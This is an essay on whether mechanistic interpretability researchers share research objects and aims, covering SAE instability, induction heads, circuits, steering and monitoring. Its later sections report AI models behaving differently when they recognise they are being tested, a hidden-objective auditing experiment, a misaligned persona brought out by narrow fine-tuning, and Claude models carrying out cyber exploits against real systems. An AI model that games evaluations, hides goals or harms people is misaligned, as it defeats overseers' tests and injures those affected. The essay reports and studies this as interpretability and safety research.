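When a latent from one SAE doesn't appear in another, the second SAE may have missed something, or it may represent the same thing with different latents. Suppose a model represents the days of the week on a plane in its activation space. Many pairs of directions can describe positions on that plane. Two SAEs could learn different pairs, and their latents would then match poorly even though both SAEs had found the plane.

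Gerasimov and colleagues think that much of the instability is of this kind. They found that the subspace that best described the unstable latents from one run described those from other runs almost as well. They also built artificial activations in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features nearly every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, even though the SAEs had found roughly the right plane.

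This makes subspaces a better candidate than single latents for what SAEs find reliably, but a much less specific one. In GPT-2, the unstable latents were spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so we can infer little about what any of them represents from knowing which subspace they occupy. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

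### Instruments that work on different principles

All this evidence comes from SAEs, and the variants are less independent than their number suggests, because TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all learn to rebuild activations from a few directions. If that objective favours compounds, they may all find the same ones, and retraining with a new seed will not reveal the mistake. Skaer would likewise have learned little about dense bodies from a second electron microscope, since it could share the first one's errors.

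Other methods have different weaknesses. A probe starts from labelled examples, so it can pick up anything that correlates with the labels. Patching results depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. Researchers who study weights need no prompts, and those who follow a model through training can check whether a component appears when the behaviour does. These methods are still applied to the same model, often with the same software library, but few errors would affect all of them in the same way.

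Induction heads are the object best supported by independent methods. Researchers at Anthropic described them in 2021 by multiplying out the weights of small models that had only attention layers. From the weights alone, they inferred that certain heads would continue repeated text by copying. Anyone can check this with a different kind of experiment, which gives a model the same string of random tokens twice. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the second half only by copying the first. During the second half, induction heads attend to the token that came right after the current token's first appearance, which is the one the model needs to copy.

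Catherine Olsson and others added the evidence from training. They also removed heads from small models one at a time, and removing induction heads did the most damage to the models' ability to use earlier text. Wang and colleagues later found induction heads without looking for them, while using path patching to trace the indirect-object circuit. The heads appear in models of many sizes from different developers.

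The existence of induction heads is more settled than what they explain. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt studied 12 models and compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry information about what task a set of examples demonstrates. Removing the function vector heads damaged the models' ability to learn a task from examples more than removing the induction heads did, especially in larger models. Many of the function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Researchers could change their minds about what induction heads explain without doubting that they exist, much as Hacking expected physicists to keep believing in electrons when their theory of electrons changed.

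### Three explanations of one small network

The history of networks trained on group operations is less encouraging. In one version of the task, a network with a single hidden layer receives two permutations of five objects, a and b, and has to output ab, the permutation that results from applying b and then a. There are only 120 permutations, so researchers can test all 14,400 possible inputs, which makes this one of the easiest targets for interpretability.

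In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and others proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation by a matrix ρ so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network could then score each possible answer c by

score(c) = trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix and the trace is as large as it can be. Chughtai and colleagues found these matrices in the network's weights and activations, and they checked their account by removing parts of the network.

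Later that year, Dashiell Stander and others studied similar networks and concluded instead that the neurons were sorting permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that send object 3 to place 5. If b sends object 1 to place 3 and a sends whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then ab sends object 1 to place 5. By combining enough facts like this, a network can work out the answer without multiplying the matrices.

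The earlier evidence had not ruled this out. One of the matrices that represent a permutation has an entry that is 1 if the permutation sends 3 to 5 and 0 if it doesn't, so a network that sorts by cosets will also appear to contain matrix entries. In 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and others reported structure that both earlier explanations had missed. They used their own explanation to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy, and the bound was at least 95% for 45% of the networks they had trained on permutations of five objects. They could not get a useful bound from either earlier explanation.

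More than one method supported each of the first two accounts. The methods agreed about the ingredients, but researchers had to interpret how the network used them, and the evidence allowed more than one interpretation. The same could happen with a circuit in a language model, where nobody can try every input. A proof is a much harder test than a matching pattern, but even the third account failed to give a 95% guarantee for more than half of the networks.

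### Features in different models

If separately trained models represent the same features, those features are unlikely to be quirks of one model. The evidence depends a lot on how close a match researchers require. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and others compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds and found that 1–5% of neurons had consistent counterparts in the others. For SAEs, according to Ghosh and colleagues, Michael Lan and others found that the spaces spanned by the features are similar across language models, even though individual features often differ.

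Newer work tries to use one dictionary for several models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of four models into a common space and trains a single SAE there, with 32 latents active at a time. When two of the models were given the same text, about 24 of their 32 active latents matched. The overlap was similar for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. *SharedSAE* (2026) freezes a dictionary from several models and trains only the parts that connect a new model to it. The shared latents accounted for 75–79% of the variation in four new models' activations, compared with 77–81% for dictionaries trained separately for each model.

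These numbers are impressive, but the researchers built in some of the agreement. The translation step is meant to make the models match, and a new model's decoder can learn whatever directions suit the shared latents. The experiments therefore show that one catalogue can describe several models nearly as well as separate catalogues could, but not that researchers studying each model independently would have arrived at that catalogue. Matching latents in two SAEs trained separately, without being made to match, would be better evidence, but individual features do worst in that comparison.

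### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features planted in them, and most of the SAEs failed to find those features. In the simplest setting, where all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 features. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, the TopK SAE recovered only 43%, and nearly all the features that any SAE found were common ones.

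Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that the encoder was the problem, because it has to estimate the active features in a single step. They replaced it with a slower search for the best few directions for each activation. Across 16 artificial settings, their method recovered the planted features almost perfectly, including in settings where ordinary SAEs did badly. They also found that agreement between a method's runs with different seeds rose with its recovery of the planted features, with a correlation of 0.90 for the dictionaries. This is a good reason to care about agreement across seeds, which researchers can measure in a real model even though they have no list of its true features.

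The correlation may not hold in real models. Choi and colleagues made each feature active independently of the others, so absorption could not occur. An SAE that absorbs features could learn the same distorted latent in every run and appear stable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial data with correlated and hierarchical features to make the test more realistic. They found that one SAE with a more elaborate encoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves. On real activations, Choi and colleagues tested only small models. Their method's dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.84 across seeds, which was better than ordinary SAEs but well below their results on artificial data.

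### Planted circuits

Researchers can plant circuits too. In 2023, David Lindner and others at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Whoever wrote the program knows which components should matter. Arthur Conmy and colleagues tried their automatic circuit search on two compiled models and recovered the planted circuits.

Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so finding a known circuit in them is a fairly easy test. In 2024, Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and others made a harder one, called InterpBench. They trained transformers to follow a known circuit and penalised any influence from components outside it. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model, but the correct circuit is still known. Some circuit-search methods did better than others on these models, so the benchmark is useful for choosing between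 them. However, the training forced each model to keep its computation inside one clean circuit, and an ordinary model may not do this.

In a related test in 2024, Eshaan Nichani and others studied simplified two-layer transformers trained on sequences in which each token depended on earlier ones in a known way. They proved that training encodes this pattern of dependence in the attention layers, and that for one kind of sequence it produces an induction head. The researchers chose the problem, but the mechanism came from training, which is closer to how induction heads arise in language models.

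### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

A good instrument should also not detect objects that aren't there. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. They had a language model explain a sample of the latents, then scored each explanation by how well it predicted which tokens would activate the latent. In many cases, particularly with larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained model.

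The latents differed, however. Those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and unlike the trained model's, they did not become more general in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the text. A rare word gives a network a distinctive input, and random layers may preserve enough of it for an SAE to find. If so, the explanation accurately describes the text rather than anything the network learned.

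Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control with GPT-2. They called it a dead-salmon baseline, after a well-known brain scan in which a dead salmon appeared to show neural activity. Explanations for the random network again scored well, but few of its latents reappeared across seeds, whereas a large group of the trained network's latents did. Comparing seeds distinguished the two networks when plausible labels could not, so it seems odd that published latents usually come with a label but rarely with a stability score.

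### Steering and monitoring

For features, Hacking's test of use is whether they help researchers control a model, monitor it, or learn something new. It also matters whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made the test of control quite precise. Suppose someone claims to have found the feature for a city's continent. They run a model on a prompt about Paris and patch in that feature from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how often the patch changes the right attribute and how often it leaves the others unchanged. The best method compared in *RAVEL* learned directions from labelled examples by trying patches and keeping what worked.

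A wider benchmark that Aaron Mueller and others published in 2025 gave a similar result. Learned directions did best at locating the variables a model uses, and SAE latents did no better than plain neurons. The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained scored close to ordinary ones: 0.73 against 0.72 on the RAVEL test, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few latents.

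These baselines are less random than they may sound. In one of them, training could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, enough to bring a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature to a similarity of 0.6 with it. So the similar scores do not prove that ordinary latents are arbitrary.

Steering has had mixed results. Early in 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and others compared ways to make Gemma 2 models write about a given concept. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. Later that year, Dana Arad and others found that this was partly because the latents that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that affect the output. When they kept only latents with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to methods that use labelled data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation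 Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a success in which latents for regular expressions helped control a model's code. But they warn that the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and note that a refusal feature found in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Monitoring requires a feature to be active whenever what it represents is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated latents in a large Gemma Scope SAE. Most latents responded to most of their new texts, but of 1,347 with very good explanations, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer. People rated 79% of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals. Wider dictionaries did worse on average. A 6% failure rate is tolerable for exploring a model, but not for a safety monitor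 that relies on one latent. Tian and colleagues excluded most of this SAE's latents before testing, so the figure may not hold for the rest. Together with the Google DeepMind results on harmful requests, these findings favour a simple probe wherever someone already knows what to look for.

### Finding something unexpected

The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI investigated why models trained on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, also misbehave on unrelated subjects. They compared how active SAE latents were before and after this training. The latent that stood out was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. This suggested that the narrow training had brought out a kind of villainous persona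 that the model had already learned from its original training text.

That looks a lot like spraying electrons, since the researchers used a latent to learn about something else. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others reached a related result without an SAE. They took one misbehaving model, averaged its activations over misaligned responses and over aligned ones, and used the difference as a direction. Removing this direction also reduced misbehaviour in models trained on different harmful data. The two groups studied different models, so we can't say they found the same direction, but their different methods both pointed to a simple internal change behind a wide range of bad behaviour.

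Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective is another favourable case. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. The successful teams could use SAEs, but they could also search the training data and question the model, so we can't tell from their success how much the SAEs contributed.

### Which objects pass

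The four main candidates for research objects do not pass the same tests.

| Object | Do independent methods agree? | Do tools recover planted examples? | Can people use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual SAE feature | Partly. Many recur across seeds, but few have support from a different kind of method. | Sometimes. It depends on the SAE and on how common the feature is. | Sometimes. There are good cases of discovery, but simpler methods usually win at known tasks. |
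| Subspace | Mostly across seeds, and probably across models. | Yes, in a small artificial test. | Yes, when researchers learn it from labelled examples. |
| Circuit | Rarely for the full list of connections. | Yes, in small models built around one. | Seldom so far. The accuracy proofs for group operations are an exception. |
| Attention-head type | Yes, for induction heads. | Yes, in simplified models trained on planted patterns. | Yes. Induction heads helped researchers explain other behaviour. |

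The subspace entries combine the large region that unstable latents share, which has no particular meaning, with a small direction learned from labelled cities, which has a specific function. Success with one is not evidence for the other. The last row is also mostly about a single type of head. Name movers, another type, have support from several variants of patching, but they come from one task and have been tested in far fewer ways.

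Circuits vary most with the choice of analysis settings, as Mahale's 15,840 analyses showed, but researchers can partly avoid this problem by making less detailed claims. The claim that "these heads copy the name" is easier to confirm by another method than a list of a thousand connections, and it is more likely to hold in the next model.

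## Whether researchers who share tools share aims and concepts

The tests drawn from Hacking are about objects, while Galison's criteria for a paradigm are about people, who can disagree about an object despite good evidence for it, or agree and be wrong, as Priestley and Lavoisier were about their test of air. Many heavy users of the shared libraries and suites have written about what they think is inside a network, how they would find out, and what they hope to achieve, and their views on these questions vary more than the software they use.

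### An inherited paradigm

In June 2025, Sharkey, then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that mechanistic interpretability has never been pre-paradigmatic. On this view, the field inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience, which studies how brains process information, and from connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with artificial neural networks. The concepts include the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that representations can overlap.

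Many of the techniques are old too. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what some neurons in a cat's brain do by finding which sights made them fire. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they read the passages that most strongly activate an SAE latent. Switching off part of a model resembles burning or cooling part of a brain. The standard for a publishable result also carried over. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported one that responded to Donald Trump in 2021.

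Sharkey divides the field's history into two "waves", which are smaller paradigms within the inherited one. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people in machine learning doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, so just finding some was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons became a problem for this wave. The second began in 2022 with a detailed study of superposition by researchers at Anthropic, and SAEs soon followed as a practical remedy. Sharkey thinks the second wave entered a crisis in 2025. Its unsolved problems include feature splitting, absorption, and the unexplained geometry of features. The worst is probably the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature.

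Shared techniques are a large part of Sharkey's evidence that a paradigm exists, while the evidence for a crisis is mostly about theory. SAEs are as easy to download as they were before the crisis, but researchers have lost confidence in their account of what SAEs find.

Sharkey's tentative candidate for a third wave is parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. If θ stands for all the weights, the method looks for components such that

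θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ

where each component is one of the model's mechanisms. The model should need as few components as possible for any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible. For example, if one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove it without changing the model's answers on unrelated subjects. Because the components have to add up to the original weights, the method cannot leave a mechanism out altogether, although it may fail to separate one from another. Sharkey admitted that the existing versions were not yet robust or scalable enough to test these hopes.

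### Replies to Sharkey

The researcher Adam Shai answered Sharkey by parodying the passage about parameter decomposition. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" and found that the passage made an equally good case for a "new" paradigm that everyone was already using. Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition does keep most second-wave ideas, because it is meant to solve second-wave problems. Shai also suspected that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic only mean that it has no good paradigm.

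The commenter TsviBT asked what else to call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. The longer discussion of Sharkey's post produced the clumsy term "pre-good-relevant-paradigm", which its proponent also applied to alignment research in general. Another participant thought it was enough to say that interpretability lacks good paradigms, and had already argued this. The mathematics of how a transformer's components combine is rigorous and general, but its description is too low-level for answering questions about the model's goals. The hypothesis that concepts are directions is at a more useful level, but it predicts little, and a researcher who fails to find a direction can blame the dataset or the model instead of the hypothesis.

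A third objection came from a commenter with a background in neuroscience, who pointed out that nearly every science turns things up or down to see what happens, so the fact that two fields both do this is weak evidence that they share a paradigm. This seems right, and it applies to activation patching too, since researchers with almost any view of what a network contains could use it. More specialised techniques are better evidence, and the same commenter found it stronger evidence that both fields use dimensionality reduction to look for cycles in neural activity.

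Sharkey accepts that the answer is partly subjective. Someone who regards interpretability as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic, because its researchers have had to fight for recognition in that field and are still establishing agreed facts and practices. Kuhn insisted on identifying the group first, which leads to the same conclusion.

Nobody in this exchange thought the current concepts were good enough. That alone does not count against Sharkey, since chemists long shared the phlogiston theory even though it was wrong. It would be more damaging if researchers did not share the concepts at all, and the literature on features suggests that they share them only loosely.

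### What "feature" and "mechanistic" mean

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" for two different things. Sometimes it means something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes it means what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The definitions in use fall on both sides of this line, and one belongs to a different network altogether:

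| Who uses it | What a feature is | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey | A property of the input that activates a particular mechanism | In the input |
| Barez and colleagues | A geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and affects how the model expresses it | In the model |
| Many users of SAEs | An entry in a learned dictionary | In a second network trained to describe the model |

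These differences affect more than wording. Two researchers could agree that a model represents Tuesday (the content) but disagree about whether the days of the week are seven features or one circular feature (the vehicle), and they would then get different answers if they counted the model's features. Shai suspected that people who call features the fundamental units of networks often mean representations in general, or SAE latents, and assume without saying so that these do something in the model. Shai thought such sloppiness was excusable and perhaps useful at this stage. A loose common word lets people exchange results before they have settled what it refers to, though they may not notice when they are talking about different things.

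Researchers also use "mechanistic" in several senses, which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguished in 2024. In a strict technical sense, it describes work that establishes how a model's internal parts cause its behaviour. In a looser sense, it covers any study of a model's internals. It can also be a cultural label for a group of people, many of whom came to the subject through AI safety. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of language models for years before that group formed, and many of them did not consider themselves part of it.

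The two communities shared methods. Vig and colleagues, who came from natural language processing, were patching activations two years before Wang and colleagues did. Even so, one of Sharkey's commenters complained that the newer community mostly ignores older work on explaining machine learning, although that work discusses many of the same failures.

Williams and colleagues use "mechanistic interpretability" broadly enough to include both communities. Also in 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed a much narrower definition that requires explanations to be causal, open to refutation, and about real entities inside the model. By that definition, someone who uses a steering direction without caring whether it is one of the model's own units is not doing mechanistic interpretability, even if they run the same code as someone who is.

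### Whether there is one right way to divide a network

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists important questions for the field, including how to divide a network into parts, or "carving neural networks at their joints". Its many co-authors worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, several universities and elsewhere. Among them were Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, and Joseph Bloom, who maintains SAELens, so people who built much of the shared infrastructure agreed on these questions. This is some evidence that researchers are converging on which questions are legitimate. But Kuhn's mature communities also believe they already know what the fundamental entities are, and the paper treats that as an open question.

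Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a neural network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the true one. They can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step when explaining how a brain works, and then explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should judge a way of dividing a model by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the model for a given purpose.

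For a pluralist, some of Sharkey's anomalies may not be problems. Feature splitting, for instance, is a problem only if one expects a single correct dictionary. Pluralism helps less with the instability that Paulo and Belrose found, because two dictionaries that differ only because of the random seed are not descriptions at different levels. A pluralist still has to explain what the unmatched latents are.

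In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description or accept several, and how anyone could be confident in an explanation when others fit the same behaviour. Researchers who call an attention head a "previous-token copier" are choosing a level of description as well as reporting a result.

The survey also describes two kinds of work on circuits. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour across a whole dataset, as Wang and colleagues did with indirect objects. Others trace how features lead to one output on one prompt, as users of circuit-tracer do. Both groups call the result a circuit, but a circuit that meets one standard can fail the other. It may explain the output on one prompt but be of little use for explaining the next, or it may work on average but leave out whatever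 decided a particular answer.

### Six research orientations

Barez and colleagues sort the field into six orientations, which are research programmes with their own goals and assumptions:

| Orientation | Aim | Measure of success | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer without fully understanding them | Performance on practical test tasks | Steering vectors, probes, behavioural tests |
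| Ambitious | Understand a model's mechanisms completely | Explanations that match the model and predict what it does | Circuit discovery with increasingly strict tests |
| Developmental | Explain how representations and abilities form during training | Mathematical signs of a transition that match the formation of a mechanism | Learning theory, analysis of representations |
| Across time | Predict and control what training will produce | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions | Studies of checkpoints, changes to training |
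| Introspective | Get models to explain themselves | Agreement between a model's reports and its mechanisms | Training in self-report, tools that turn activations into text |
| Automated | Analyse large models with little human labour | Coverage, scale and faithfulness | SAEs, circuit discovery, language-model agents |

Different research programmes use some of the same tools. Researchers in both the ambitious and the automated programmes use circuit discovery. Developmental researchers use saved checkpoints to explain how a mechanism forms, while those working across time use them to predict a bad behaviour early enough to prevent it. Barez and colleagues define a method as something that researchers in different orientations can use, which is very close to what Galison observed about instruments.

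Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective shows how much the standards can differ. The survey counts it as pragmatic work because teams succeeded if they found the objective by any method. Three teams succeeded, but an ambitious researcher would also want to know how the model represented the objective and used it to choose its answers, which the teams didn't have to explain.

One person can belong to several of these orientations, so they are not rival schools like those in optics before Newton. The boundaries between them come from the survey, and researchers might sort their own work differently. Still, an observer could not tell from the tools in the last column which of the aims in the second column a laboratory had.

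### Two laboratories change their aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it no longer aimed for a nearly complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. It would instead work on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress with "proxy tasks". These are tasks that researchers can test on today's models, chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal.

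In the main example, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction associated with this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The team could tell from this that the original score was misleading without a complete account of how the model recognised tests.

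Nanda and colleagues said their new approach was no longer mechanistic interpretability, though they thought the label unimportant. They said the skills, tools and research taste they had developed would transfer to other safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. Several of these researchers had made or improved the shared tools. Arthur Conmy, for example, had automated the search for circuits, and Callum McDougall had led the work on Gemma Scope 2.

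Nanda seems to have given up a research aim as well as a schedule. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reported that the field's most ambitious vision, which Nanda once shared, is "probably dead".

One critic replied to the announcement that nobody could have predicted the uses of mechanics or evolution before Newton and Darwin had their theories, so research that has to justify itself by its expected impact will miss the most important discoveries. Another reader took the opposite view, quoting Kuhn's claim that paradigms gain their status by solving problems that practitioners recognise as acute. On this reading, agreement on proxy tasks is a sign that the field is maturing. That may be true, but researchers would be agreeing on what counts as success, not on what models contain.

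Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main project had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and had begun describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

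Besides the difficulty of complete explanation, Lindsey gives reasons from outside interpretability. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch trouble by reading what they write. Claude models and others had misbehaved in serious ways, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. Tools that translate activations into text were working well enough for Anthropic to build production monitors on them, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

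Some researchers, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, continued to defend the ambitious programme. Gao proposed starting with fairly loose measures of whether an explanation is correct, then tightening them as methods improve. Supporters argue that partial understanding can never rule out a hidden failure. By the end of 2026, people who used many of the same techniques disagreed about whether their original goal was worth pursuing.

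### Tools that outlived their first purpose

In Galison's account, an instrument can stay in use when the ideas around it change, and several interpretability tools have done so. Reading and changing activations was as useful for exposing Claude's awareness of tests as it had been for finding circuits. Researchers have also found new uses for shared infrastructure. Neuronpedia is best known for displaying SAE latents, but when Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced an instrument called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October, they put an interactive demonstration there, using an open Qwen model.

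The J++ lens improves on the Jacobian lens, an earlier tool that turns an activation in a middle layer into a list of words. The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes to the activation would affect the output and averages these estimates over many token positions, some of which give very noisy estimates. The J++ lens groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. Users can substitute it for the old lens without changing the rest of their code, and unlike an SAE, it does not need a dictionary of features.

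This is good evidence that the infrastructure does not depend on the aim of complete explanation. It is weaker evidence that the infrastructure can survive a change of theory, because a team can change its aim without changing its theory. Lindsey's team still writes about the concepts that models represent, and Nanda's team still steers with directions. Both teams changed their aims more than their views of what is inside the models. These changes are also recent, at most about two years old, whereas spectroscopy outlived the old quantum theory by decades.

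A dispute about neurons is a better test because it concerns what a network's basic parts are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The model's last layer seemed full of such arbitrary mixtures, and researchers concluded that they would have to untangle networks before they could study them. Cammarata instead attributes the apparent mixtures to weak tools and flaws in the model's design. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata now regards a network's own neurons and circuits as its natural parts.

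Cammarata works at Goodfire, where Sharkey was promoting parameter decomposition in 2025. So different people at one company have held that networks consist of neurons or of mechanisms spread across many weights, while much of the rest of the field was looking for directions.

Researchers who favour neurons as the unit of analysis still use many of the old methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of what they do, and readings from the Jacobian lens. The first two are also the usual ways of interpreting an SAE latent. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and steering with them worked about as well as trained methods. These results show that neurons are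 useful but, like other steering results, do not show that neurons are the units the model is built from.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions on any given input depend mostly on a small share of its neurons, though it doesn't show whether each of those neurons has only one function.

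If Cammarata is right, researchers will have moved from studying neurons to studying dictionary latents and back, while still reading top-activating passages, switching units off and measuring the output. Sharkey could reasonably count this continuity as evidence for a paradigm of methods. But these researchers do not yet form a paradigm community by Galison's first criterion, because they disagree about the basic units of what they study.

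### Alignment research that does not look inside models

Very little of this dispute involves the rest of alignment research. Barez and colleagues observe that current studies generally treat interpretability and alignment as separate problems. A researcher who understands the circuit behind a model's refusals can audit or change it, but needs another way to decide what the model should refuse. People who work on that question write principles for models, collect human judgements and design training methods.

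Many safety measures also work without any view about features. Developers filter harmful requests, put safety instructions in prompts and train models to refuse. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Kyle O'Brien and others, who removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models remained resistant after 10,000 steps of further training on such text. This substantial safety result would hold whether networks are made of neurons, directions or something else. Researchers who test behaviour share tools such as Inspect and Petri, but they can use them without agreeing on a theory of what is inside a model.

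The work is divided this way even within one company. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that develops training methods and tests whether models stay honest and harmless, while Lindsey's team studies the models' internals. The teams also work together on some projects, such as an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents that the alignment page lists and Lindsey cites as an example of what interpretability researchers have been contributing to. For this, the teams have to agree on what the model did and which evidence helps explain it. They can do that without agreeing on what a feature is, and the alignment researchers may have no opinion about it.

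## How much the spread of a tool should count as evidence

The spread of a tool could be evidence that researchers agree, but it cannot prove it, because people can share a tool while disagreeing about what it finds. A fact is evidence for a hypothesis if the fact is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. So anyone who infers agreement from a tool's wide adoption has to estimate how probable that adoption would have been without agreement.

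### A worked example

Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.30 that interpretability researchers are converging on the same research objects. If they are, a good tool for studying those objects will probably spread, so wide adoption gets a probability of 0.9. But a free and convenient tool may spread anyway, so adoption gets 0.6 if they are not converging. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) By Bayes' rule, the probability of convergence given wide adoption is

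(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

The observer then checks whether independent methods pick out the same objects. If they do, that result is given a probability of 0.6 if researchers are converging and 0.1 if they aren't. The first figure isn't higher because researchers can agree on an object without such support, and some methods may miss a real object.

| Observation | Probability if converging | Probability if not | Ratio | Probability of convergence afterwards |
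|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.30 |
| Wide adoption | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Wide adoption, then independent methods agree | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.79 |
| Wide adoption, then independent methods disagree | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Agreement between methods is less likely than adoption under either hypothesis, but it is much stronger evidence because its likelihood ratio is 6 rather than 1.5.

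The calculation assumes that the two observations are independent once we know whether researchers are converging. This means that among fields that are not converging, those with popular tools must be no more likely than the rest to have methods that agree. That could easily be false, because two methods can share an artifact if everyone uses the same library and the same few models. Wide adoption therefore makes misleading agreement more likely. Raising the 0.1 to 0.3 to allow for this would lower the final probability from 0.79 to 0.56.

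Real methods agree well about induction heads and much less about individual SAE latents, so it makes sense to do the second step separately for each object. The first step depends mostly on the 0.6, the chance that a tool would spread without convergence. If that chance were 0.2, the tool's adoption would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.66, but if it were 0.85, adoption would raise it only to 0.31.

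### Other reasons for a tool to spread

A tool can spread because the whole field is growing. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. It attributes the demand for this work to the boom in language models, since people want to understand models more as they rely on them more. Downloads of a library would therefore rise even if the share of researchers who chose it stayed the same.

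Computing costs also push people towards the same tools. According to Barez and colleagues, training cross-layer transcoders, whose features can affect several later layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists a compute budget of $12,000 for each fellow at MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. At a few dollars per GPU-hour, one such training run could use up most of that budget, so a fellow has a good reason to download transcoders that are already trained, whatever they believe about features.

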